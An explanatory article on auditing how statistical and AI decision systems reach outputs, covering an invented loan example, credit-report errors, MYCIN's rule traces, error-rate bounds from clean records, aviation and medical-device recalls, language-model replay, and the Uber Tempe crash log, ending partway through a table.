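# Auditing how statistical and AI systems reach their decisions, especially when they are new

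## What a decision path is and where errors enter it

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use statistical and artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. These systems take in data about a case and return an output, such as a credit score, a diagnosis or a ranking of job applicants. Auditing a decision path means tracing one wrong output back through everything that produced it to find the error.

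The decision path is the chain from input data through preparation, model, threshold and software to the action the organisation takes. The model, the formula or program that turns the data into a score or label, is only one link. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) uses the term "decision pipeline" in much the same sense. It explains that a poor decision may result from invalid sensor readings, a designer's bad choice of data, or a model applied where it was unsuitable. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose an organisation gives it or in the assumptions of the people who design and use it.

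### One refusal, five causes

An invented loan application shows the stages. The applicant earns €42,000 a year and has worked for the same employer for four years. A clerk types these facts into a form, and a program then cleans the entries, fills any gaps and converts them to the units that the model needs. The model starts at 500 points, adds 3 points for every €1,000 of income and 10 points for every year with the employer:

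500 + (3 × 42) + (10 × 4) = 666

The lender's threshold is 640, so this applicant should get the loan. A second clerk reads the file and signs, with authority to overrule the score. Suppose that the lender refuses all the same. Any one of these errors would be enough:

| Stage | Error | Score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | The clerk types €4,200 for €42,000 | 553 | 640 |
| Preparation | The employment field arrives empty and the program fills it with zero | 626 | 640 |
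| Model | The model takes off 35 points for applying by telephone | 631 | 640 |
| Threshold | Someone enters the cut-off for a larger kind of loan | 666 | 680 |
| Human sign-off | The clerk signs without reading a letter that should have changed the result | 626 | 640 |

The telephone penalty comes from the lender's old loans. Years ago the lender ran a telephone campaign aimed at people already in financial trouble, and many of them failed to repay. The campaign ended, but the pattern stayed in the data and passed into the model. In the sign-off case, the applicant has just moved to a sister company, so the form correctly shows zero years with the new employer. The lender's policy counts such a transfer as continuous employment. The employer's letter is in the file, but the second clerk, who never overrules a score, does not read the letter.

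The applicant receives the same refusal in all five cases. The score cannot always identify the error either, because the preparation error and the sign-off error both produce 626. A failure mode is a distinct way of going wrong, defined by its cause rather than its symptom, so the table lists five failure modes with the same symptom. Some also affect more people than others, since the typing slip hurts one person and the wrong threshold hurts everyone who scores between 640 and 679.

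Errors are common in credit files. In an older study by the US Federal Trade Commission, consumers disputed the errors they found in their credit reports. Of the consumers in the study, 20% had at least one report changed after a dispute, and 13% had a credit score changed. Only 5% had errors that might have affected their chance of getting credit or its terms. An auditor who finds a wrong input therefore still has to show that it affected the decision.

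Preparation errors can cause harm much faster. The CFPB (2025), the US regulator of consumer finance, described one in a consent order against the credit bureau Equifax. On 17 March 2022, a code change on the company's scoring server caused some calculations, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, to use a fixed date instead of the current one. Standard scoring formulas then ran on the wrong values, so inspecting only the formulas would not have revealed the error. By the time the error ended on 8 April, more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 had lost 25 points or more.

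The same order contains a real case in which one symptom had several causes. Another coding error in March 2022 duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 consumer files. Equifax corrected that code in April but later found 10,000 more duplicates, some dating back to at least January 2020, and identified three of its systems as further sources.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer score to sort unemployed people into three groups. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, reports that clerks could reject the computer's choice but, according to early statistics, did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. That figure alone proves little, because a careful clerk would seldom overrule an accurate system. The reasons are more informative, since most staff lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if anyone later questioned a decision.

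Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the habit of accepting a machine's suggestions without checking them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the three positive studies that did the same found much weaker effects. Many of the stronger results came from paid online participants with no stake in the answer. Expertise and a real task seem to help, but the Polish clerks had both and still let nearly everything through.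 A signature at the end of a decision path is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the earlier steps.

### Path audits and outcome audits

A path audit examines how a system produced particular outputs, in order to locate errors. An outcome audit measures how often outputs are right or wrong, without examining how the system produced them. A lender that compares two years of approvals with repayments is running an outcome audit.

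*Whose Alignment?* (2026), a paper on language models in organisational decisions, asks whether decisions are "reached in the right way", as well as whether they are correct and fair. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) gives an example in which a user wants to check both the result and the path to it. An AI system writes software for an economic model of a market. The user can compare the result with what economists would expect, and can separately read the code to see whether it contains the right assumptions about how the market works.

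Outcome audits and path audits miss different things. Repayment figures leave out applicants who were wrongly refused, because they never had a loan to repay. The figures also don't show when a faulty process led to the right decision. Suppose the lender's form drops the last digit of every income. An applicant who earns €20,000 and has four years with an employer scores 600 with the correct income and 546 with the wrong one, and is refused either way. An outcome audit would count that refusal as correct, whereas a path audit could catch the faulty form before it causes someone else to be wrongly refused. But a path audit of one case doesn't show how many other cases share its fault. Finding that out requires outcome figures, and a new system has few of them.

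A system's auditability is the set of properties of the system and its records that make a path audit possible. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for a system's capacity to be independently assessed against set standards. The paper distinguishes auditability from transparency, which concerns what information about a system is available, and from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how the system works. For example, an organisation can publish a great deal about its model but keep no record of how the model handled a particular applicant's case.

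If the preparation program overwrites an empty employment field with zero and keeps no copy of the original, an auditor examining the score of 626 cannot tell a missing value from a new job. One source of such gaps is what Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity," in which the people who build and run a system do not think to record something that later turns out to matter. They warn that incomplete records can also lead an investigator to the wrong part of the process. But indiscriminate recording can make the useful entries hard to find.

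### MYCIN and the readable rule

The loan score above is a readable model, meaning that a person can follow its full calculation. A short decision tree, which leads from one question to the next until it reaches an answer, is also readable. An opaque model's calculation is too large or tangled for a person to follow directly. Secrecy is a separate obstacle that can prevent people from examining even a readable model. The Polish job centres used a scoring system with 24 data points, but AlgorithmWatch reports that the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, had to go to court before it could publish the interview questions and scoring rules.

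Path audits of a computer's reasoning are about as old as medical AI. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on severe infections. It held several hundred if-then rules drawn from medical experts. Under one rule, two laboratory observations about a bacterium count as "strongly suggestive evidence", with a certainty of 0.8, that it belongs to the genus *Neisseria*. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, to the rules that could settle it and the facts those rules needed. It had to ask the doctor for some of those facts.

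MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool. Members of the project recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule under consideration in program code. The team realised that a doctor could use the same display if it were in English. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY, which traced the reasoning up towards the main goal, and added HOW, which traced it down towards the evidence.

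*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a sample session with MYCIN. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN displays Rule 037, under which an infection from outside the hospital would be strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY brings up Rule 003, which uses the family to identify the exact organism. The doctor then types HOW to ask about two facts that MYCIN is treating as established. For one, the program cites Rule 027. For the other, a laboratory stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered. In the loan example, an auditor would reach the mistyped income at this point.

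All this relied on the history tree, a record that MYCIN built as it ran. For every goal, the tree stored whether the program had asked the user or tried rules, which rules had succeeded, and why the others had failed. The program could therefore also explain why it had *not* reached a particular conclusion.

William Clancey found the limit of these explanations when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule bars the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. MYCIN could cite the rule but could not justify it, because the program did not contain the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes a similar gap in the order of questions. MYCIN often took up one possibility before another only because of the order in which people had entered the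 rules. A complete trace of the rules showed what the program had done, but not whether the rules were any good.

### From rules to learned weights

The designers of a trained model choose the general form of a formula, and a training program sets the numbers in it, called weights, from data. The program runs the formula on past cases with known outcomes, measures how far its outputs are from those outcomes, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap, usually many times over. Afterwards the weights stay fixed while the model handles new cases. The invented lender's model deducts 35 points for a telephone call because that number fitted the old loans better in training, not because anyone chose it. The method's great advantage, as Singh and colleagues note, is that it works on problems for which people would struggle to write rules, such as recognising objects in photographs.

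A trained model with few weights can still be readable, but one with thousands or billions loses most of what made MYCIN easy to question. A doctor could dispute the medical content of each MYCIN rule, and an expert could correct each rule separately. A single weight among millions has no meaning on its own, and changing it may alter the output for many unrelated cases. The model also has no short list of rules to print in answer to WHY.

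Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system actually computed. MYCIN's explanations were guaranteed to be faithful because they displayed the rules it had used. There is no such guarantee for an opaque model, because someone has to produce the explanation by a separate method, and it can be plausible but wrong. For example, the lender's clerk might tell the refused applicant that she has too much debt, which sounds sensible even though debt is not one of the model's inputs.

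Most of today's opaque models are neural networks. A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each made of many small units. In a common design, a unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The numbers that a network computes at an internal layer for a given input are its activations. The network applies the same weights to every loan applicant, while the activations differ between applicants. Engineers with access to the network can record every activation exactly, but activations are hard to interpret because they come without labels and a single unit may respond to several apparently unrelated things.

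A language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers train it first on very large amounts of text and then, usually, on examples and ratings that make it follow instructions. When someone uses the model, software splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because it often picks tokens partly at random, the same request can produce different answers. A language model will also explain a decision if a user asks, but it generates the explanation in the same way, and nothing in that procedure ensures that the explanation describes how the model reached the decision.

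An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions as well as generating text. Surrounding software carries out each action, such as searching a database or running code, and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. The agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results on one task. A lending agent might fetch an applicant's payslips, work out her income, look up the lender's policy and draft the decision. If it misreads a payslip at step three, that error can lead to a refusal letter at step forty.

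## Why a new system needs more auditing than an established one

In its first months, a new system has handled few cases and people have noticed few of its failures. The results that would expose a wrong decision, such as whether a borrower repays, may be years away. An organisation therefore can't yet tell from an outcome audit how safe the system is. It can also learn more from each failure it traces now than it will later, because most of these failures will be of a kind it hasn't met before.

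### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each case, and that the cases are independent, meaning that a failure on one does not change the chance of a failure on the next. The chance of getting through n cases with no failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

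(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper bound is

p ≈ 3/n

Suppose a lender checks 300 decisions by a new model and finds no errors. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the model's error rate is about 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be much lower, even zero. But a model that wrongs 1 applicant in 100 would get through 300 cases without a mistake about one time in twenty, so the lender cannot yet rule out rates just below 1%. At 50,000 decisions a year, a 1% error rate would mean 500 wrong decisions.

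The rule also holds only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Applicants rarely find out that a lender wrongly refused them, so the lender can't take a lack of complaints to mean there were no failures.

Even a system with a long record runs into this limit when the failure is rare. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) puts the company's record at more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, but in the best case, with no fatal crashes in those miles, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be 3 in 270 million, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

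American traffic as a whole has almost exactly that death rate. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, projects 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025 and 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the non-profit National Safety Council, gives 1.12 for the first half of 2026. So 270 million miles without a fatal crash would barely support the claim that the cars kill no more often than average traffic, and would not support it if the first-quarter figure were the benchmark. The comparison is loose because the official rates count deaths rather than fatal crashes and cover every kind of road.

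In their 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation in reverse. American drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet of self-driving cars would have needed to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet, from which Waymo grew, had then driven about 1.3 million miles, and Waymo has now driven nearly 275 million.

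But no fleet is perfect, and estimating a death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive until it had been involved in (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, more than thirty times what Waymo has driven.

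*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others based such calculations on the Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This seems to matter little for these two figures. The 275 million comes from the formula above, which doesn't use the bell curve, and the bell curve is a fair approximation with 96 deaths.

In the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher on a mailing list for safety engineers makes a better objection, arguing that engineers take many precautions before putting a car on the road, so its mileage adds to the confidence they already had. This is right, and good evidence from before launch can shorten the wait. But it also means that the case for a new system rests mostly on pre-launch evidence that has hardly been tested in use. The same researcher still finds the simple calculation useful for identifying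 claims that would be too strong even if every mile counted in full.

Waymo's record is already strong for more common harms. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 0.01 crashes involving serious injury or death, against 0.21. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. An outcome audit can therefore establish how Waymo compares with human drivers on injuries, but not yet on deaths. Most new systems have handled far fewer cases than Waymo has driven miles, so their owners may be as unsure about ordinary failures as Waymo is about deaths.

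A system's record also covers only the conditions in which it has operated. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it has limited mileage. The company began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on them without passengers. According to Sataua, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November 2026, and six days later the state barred its driverless cars from freeways. Regulators also cited a car that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles. Similar incidents in May had led to corrective changes, but the cars kept entering construction zones. Regulators acted on what particular cars had done in the recent incidents, which would not appear in a table of crash rates because Waymo reports no injuries or collisions from them.

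### How many kinds of failure remain unseen

An auditor also needs to know how many ways of failing nobody has met yet. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out an estimate while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. To use it here, sort all the failures so far into kinds and count the kinds that have turned up exactly once. Then:

chance that the next failure is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen once / all failures

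The reason is that someone who had seen all but one of the past failures would be surprised by the remaining one exactly when its kind has occurred only once. The fraction above is therefore the share of past failures that would have come as a surprise, and the next failure is in much the same position as each of them.

The same result follows from algebra. If kind i makes up a share qᵢ of all failures, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once among N failures is the sum over all kinds of N × qᵢ × (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing by N gives the sum of qᵢ × (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, which is the chance that one failure belongs to a kind absent from the other N − 1.

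Some invented figures for a hospital system show the difference that experience makes:

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Failures so far | 40 | 400 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | 25 | 20 |
| Chance that the next failure is of an unseen kind | 25/40 = 62.5% | 20/400 = 5% |

When the system is new, a list of its known problems would cover fewer than 40% of the failures about to happen at the hospital, compared with 95% later on.

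With only 40 failures, the estimate is rough. It also treats all failures alike, so the remaining 5% could include a fatal one. And it assumes that the mix of failures stays the same, but repairs change it. If staff fix the most common problem, rare ones make up more of the remaining failures, so the share of surprises can rise even as the system gets safer. It is probably better to restart the count after a large repair.

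The formula is useless unless someone has traced each failure to its cause. If each of the five different errors in the loan example happened once, the lender would have five refusals. When the lender sorts them by symptom, all five are of one kind. No kind has occurred exactly once, so the estimate is zero, and the lender concludes that it has seen everything. When it sorts them by cause, there are five kinds seen once each, so the estimate is 100%, and the lender concludes that it has seen almost nothing.

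Auditors can also mistake one problem for several. At Equifax, one faulty date made several calculations wrong, and logging each error as a separate problem would have overstated the variety of problems. A workable test for whether two failures are the same problem is whether a single repair would have prevented both.

Finding an error early also protects more people. If a preparation error affects 1 applicant in 1,000 and the lender will handle 10,000 applications a month for three years, fixing it after one month spares 350 people, while fixing it after 30 months spares 60. Tracing failures is easier at the start too, because staff can cover all of the first 40 but may have to sample from the next few hundred.

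### How airliners became reliable

The sociologist John Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that, despite appearances, aviation does not show that thorough testing before launch can replace the extra auditing a new system needs.

The US aviation regulator expects each safety-critical system in an airliner to average more than a billion hours between failures. A single test system would have to run for over 114,000 years to complete a billion hours without failure. Even that would not be enough, because by the rule of three, a failure-free run of that length only puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 per billion hours. Testing many copies at once would shorten the test, but not enough to make it practical.

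Engineers estimate the chance that a part and its backup will both fail by multiplying their individual chances of failure. If two parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and the aircraft needs only one of them, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. This calculation is valid only if the parts fail independently, and often they don't. For example, birds fly in flocks, so when one bird hits an engine, another may hit the other engine. Regulators test engines by firing freshly killed birds into them from a cannon while they run, but specialists still disagree about which species to use, how many birds to fire and how fast.

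Once new airliners have flown enough hours for anyone to check, most prove about as reliable as the regulator expected, though on this reasoning nobody should be able to predict that. Downer's explanation is that new airliners differ little from earlier ones. Manufacturers have refined the same basic design for almost seventy years. They investigate failures in service at great length, correct what they find and change little else, so the lessons still apply to the next aircraft. Electronic flight controls and composite materials could save airlines a lot of fuel, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used both for decades.

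The de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, shows what happens when an investigation fails. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, recounts how metal fatigue brought one down in 1954. The aircraft was lost in the water, and investigators couldn't work out the cause. Four months later, a second Comet crashed for the same reason. The authorities halted flights and recovered the wreckage only after the second crash. They then learned that stress had built up at the corners of the square windows, a design flaw that crash counts alone would not have revealed.

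Downer calls a failure an "epistemic accident" when it results from a reasonable belief that turns out to be false. Such accidents are more likely in innovative designs, where engineers have less experience to draw on, and they tend to recur until someone finds the false belief. He contrasts them with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", in which several trivial faults coincide. Perrow's main example is the near-catastrophe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The same coincidence is unlikely to happen again, and engineers learn little from it.

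Path audits are limited because some failures are flukes, and an auditor may spend weeks on one before finding that out. But if Downer is right, flukes should make up a smaller share of failures in an innovative system than in a mature one, so auditing the innovative system should be a better use of effort.

Downer uses Concorde, the supersonic airliner, as an example of what happens when designers abandon the familiar. Only 14 entered service, and together they made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003. Concorde had one serious accident, in July 2000, but in so few flights that Downer concludes it was roughly ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners.

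Concorde crashed once in 50,000 flights, but a single crash is weak evidence for a rate. The 95% interval runs from about 1 crash in 2 million flights to about 1 in 9,000. Concorde better illustrates how little a spotless record shows about safety. On the day before the accident, it had flown for 24 years without a disaster. Even if we credit it with all 50,000 flights, the rule of three would rule out only crash rates above about 1 in 17,000 flights.

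### Recalls of AI medical devices

Downer's argument rests on the history of one industry. Medical devices are the best place to measure directly when in a product's life failures occur, because US manufacturers' recalls are on public record. In August 2025 Lee, Kramer and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the recall database of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, under which the maker must show that a device is much like one already on sale but does not have to run a prospective test on patients.

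Sixty of the 950 devices were recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of those, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. Seventy-nine of the recalls (43.4%) came within 12 months of clearance, about double the share that earlier research had found for 510(k) devices in general.

The 43.4% figure overstates how dominant early failure is. The researchers collected their data in November 2024, when a device that the FDA cleared in January 2024 had been on the market for less than a year. Any recall it had was bound to count as early, and any later recalls had not yet happened. The many recent devices in the sample therefore raise the early share.

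A fairer measure is the share of devices still free of any recall after a given time. Lee and colleagues estimated this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each device only for as long as researchers could observe it. The shares were 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. Of the devices with no recall in the first year, then, about 96.8% (93.5 divided by 96.6) also had none in the next two. This means an average of about 1.6% of the remaining devices had a first recall in each of those two years.

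| Time since clearance | Recall-free at the start | Recall-free at the end | First recalls per year among devices not yet recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100% | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| Years 2 and 3 | 96.6% | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 93.5% | 91.8% | 0.9% |

Even after correcting for short follow-up, the first-year failure rate is about twice that of the next two years and nearly four times that of the last two.

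The yearly recall rate can fall with age even if no individual device gets safer. If some devices are badly made and the rest are sound, the bad ones will tend to be recalled early, leaving a sounder group behind. The advice for auditors is similar whether devices improve or the bad ones are recalled first, because nobody knows at the start which group a new device belongs to. Five years without a recall is some reason to trust a device, but it is not a reason to trust a new product from the same maker. The table covers only 60 devices and leaves out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls.

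Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation before launch had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after allowing for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

That last result fits a well-known argument against spending much effort on how a system reaches its decisions, which the philosopher Alex John London made in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that medicine is right to use such treatments because trials show that they work. Medical theories about mechanism have often been wrong, and some led doctors to harm patients. When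 people understand causes this poorly, he prefers a system with verified accuracy to one with a good explanation.

A convincing explanation of how a model works doesn't replace testing whether it works. A complete trace of MYCIN's rules, for example, didn't prove that the rules were sound. If a hospital could have only a good trial of a model or a good explanation of it, it should choose the trial.

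London's argument depends on evidence that a new system lacks. An enormous number of patients had taken aspirin by the time anyone worked out its mechanism. If a drug trial with 3,000 patients finds no case of some dangerous side effect, the upper bound on that side effect's rate is still 1 in 1,000, which is why regulators go on collecting reports after a drug goes on sale. Evidence about aspirin also accumulates because aspirin is always the same molecule, whereas a developer can retrain a diagnostic model next month, and the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

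A path audit also doesn't require anyone to understand the mechanism. When a patient on lithium falls ill, the hospital can check which dose the doctor ordered, what the pharmacist dispensed, and whether the blood test came from the right person. It can find the error without knowing how lithium affects the brain. Four of the five errors in the loan example were also outside the model. London's case against demanding an explanation of every opaque model before anyone uses it doesn't extend to tracing failures, and it is weakest when a system is new and there are few outcomes to rely on in place of an explanation.

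### Flaws that surface late

Some failures take years to appear. In April 1988, part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant. The aircraft was built in 1969. According to Downer, Boeing's engineers had put half a fuselage through 150,000 pressurization cycles, twice the design life, and found no major cracks. But their test piece was new, dry and properly bonded, whereas the Aloha aircraft had a bonding fault and had spent years in warm, salty air.

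Software flaws can stay hidden for decades. A serious security hole in Bash, a program found on most Unix computers, went unnoticed from 1989 to 2014. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied seven and a half years of security flaws in the operating system OpenBSD and found that 62% had been there when the period began. People reported these old flaws less often over time, which supports the idea that software matures. But the decline was slow, and half of the old flaws lasted for at least 2.6 years.

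*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) describes a pattern that complicates the case for auditing new systems more than established ones. New software often has a quiet period before anyone reports a first security flaw, which makes the early period look safer. The length of this quiet period depends mainly on how familiar attackers are with the program.

Security flaws usually do harm only after someone finds them, whereas an ordinary error, such as a program filling empty fields with zero, hurts people from the first day. A lack of early security problems may therefore only mean that nobody has tried very hard to break the system. Where attackers have something to gain, auditors should do some of the searching for flaws themselves.

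Late failures are also a reason not to stop auditing after a fixed time. A model may stay the same while the world around it changes. The lender's model, for example, kept its penalty for telephoning after the telephone campaign ended. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't account for such changes, because it describes only the mix of failures the system has produced so far.

### When the model keeps changing

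Airliner designs change slowly and aspirin doesn't change at all, but AI developers may replace a model every few months. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

Waymo gives reasonable grounds for pooling the miles from all its releases. Splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part for a firm conclusion, and most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown. Safety researchers have long pooled data on different versions of emergency braking. The company also treats the safety of the next release as a separate question, which it tries to answer with tests before launch.

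Pooling audit results across models can hide a higher error rate in the newest one. For example, the lender replaces its model every three months and checks 2,000 decisions by each one. After eight models and no errors, it has 16,000 clean decisions, which give a bound of about 0.02% on the eight models' *average* error rate. But if the newest model errs in 0.1% of cases, five times that bound, it still has about a 14% chance of making no mistakes in its 2,000 decisions. Those 2,000 decisions alone give a bound of 0.15% for the newest model.

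Retraining largely restarts the early period for the model itself, because it can change any of the weights, but the rest of the decision path may stay the same. What the lender learned about the form, the preparation program and the threshold still holds if they are unchanged and the new model uses its inputs in the same way. If the old model ignored the employment field, for example, the error of filling it with zero would have stayed hidden until a new model relied on that field.

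Aviation regulators handle a similar problem by asking how earlier aircraft performed and whether the changes could make that performance worse. A lender can similarly run its old and new models on the same 10,000 stored applications. If the models disagree on 300, those are the first cases to trace. Agreement on the rest is reassuring only for applicants like those in the stored applications, and even for them both models may be wrong.

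An organisation can start to audit a system less closely once the current version has a long enough record, given the harm its errors could cause. A lender willing to accept 1 wrong decision in 1,000 needs about 3,000 checked decisions with no errors, or about 4,700 if one error is found. A hospital that will accept only 1 in 100,000 needs 300,000 with no errors, and may replace the model before it has checked that many. The Good–Turing share should also be low, because if most failures are still of a new kind, the system's owners don't yet understand it. The organisation should return to closer auditing after any substantial change to the model, the data or the people the system serves.

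Auditors can safely trace fewer routine decisions as a system becomes established, but serious failures deserve a full investigation at any age. Airliners have been refined for almost seventy years, and Downer notes that investigators still sometimes spend years searching the ocean floor for the cause of a crash. Some AI companies now publish their own investigations of serious failures.

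## Keeping records and choosing which decisions to trace

A path audit relies on records that somebody chose to keep before anything went wrong. To replay a decision, meaning to run it again from its stored parts, an auditor needs everything that could have changed the result, in the form it had on the day. Suppose that the lender now also uses a language model to summarise each applicant's documents for the second clerk. A full record of one refusal would then contain these parts:

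| What to store | Question it settles |
|---|---|
| Raw inputs: the form as typed, the payslip, the employer's letter | Did the first clerk mistype the income? |
| Prepared inputs: the numbers that reached the scoring model | Did the program fill an empty field with zero? |
| Versions of the models and the code | Did an update that week introduce the fault? |
| Settings, such as the loan type and the language model's sampling options | Did the system treat a small loan as a large one? |
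| Instructions to the language model | Did they tell it to skip letters? |
| Retrieved documents, as they read that day | Did the summary rely on an old policy? |
| Intermediate outputs: the summary, the points for each input | Did the summary leave out the letter? |
| Threshold | Was the cut-off 640 or 680? |
| Human action: who signed, what they opened, what they changed | Did the second clerk open the letter? |

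Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, tested part of such a record on a very simple model, a straight line fitted to data. They stored the data, the cleaning steps and the final formula. They then followed the record by hand in a spreadsheet, removing the empty rows, rescaling the input and fitting the line, and arrived at the same formula. This is a small test, and nobody can replay an opaque model in a spreadsheet. More usefully, they note that popular record-keeping software tracks versions of models and datasets but was not built to capture preparation steps. Equifax's fixed date was an error in one of those steps.

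### Why the same prompt can give two answers

Replay is harder with a language model. The same prompt often gives different answers, even when an engineer switches off the random choice of tokens so that the software always takes the most probable one.

The usual reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the other 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a large network does billions of additions, and a server may group them differently depending on how many other users' requests it is handling. The probabilities then differ very slightly between runs. This affects the output only when the two most probable tokens are almost equally probable,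 because a tiny difference can then change which one is chosen. Every later token depends on the text so far, so the rest of the answer can change too.

An auditor who reruns a prompt and gets a different answer therefore hasn't shown that the record is false. It makes more sense to rerun the prompt many times. If it leads to approval in 47 of 50 runs and refusal in 3, the original refusal was mostly chance, and the fault is that the applicant's loan depended on how busy a server was.

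The auditor can also feed the recorded answer back through the model and check the probability of each recorded token. The model generates no new tokens in this test, so rounding differences stay small. If sampling was off when the answer was generated, every recorded token should rank at or very near the top by probability. A token that ranks far lower suggests that the record lists the wrong model or leaves out part of the prompt. These checks require the original model, which the supplier may have withdrawn if the lender rents it over the internet. The lender therefore has to store the answer and the intermediate outputs when they are produced.

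### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo being tested by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's log.

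The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other" and predicted where the object would go. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software classified the woman, and the speeds below come from NTSB's final report.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
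|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
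| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |
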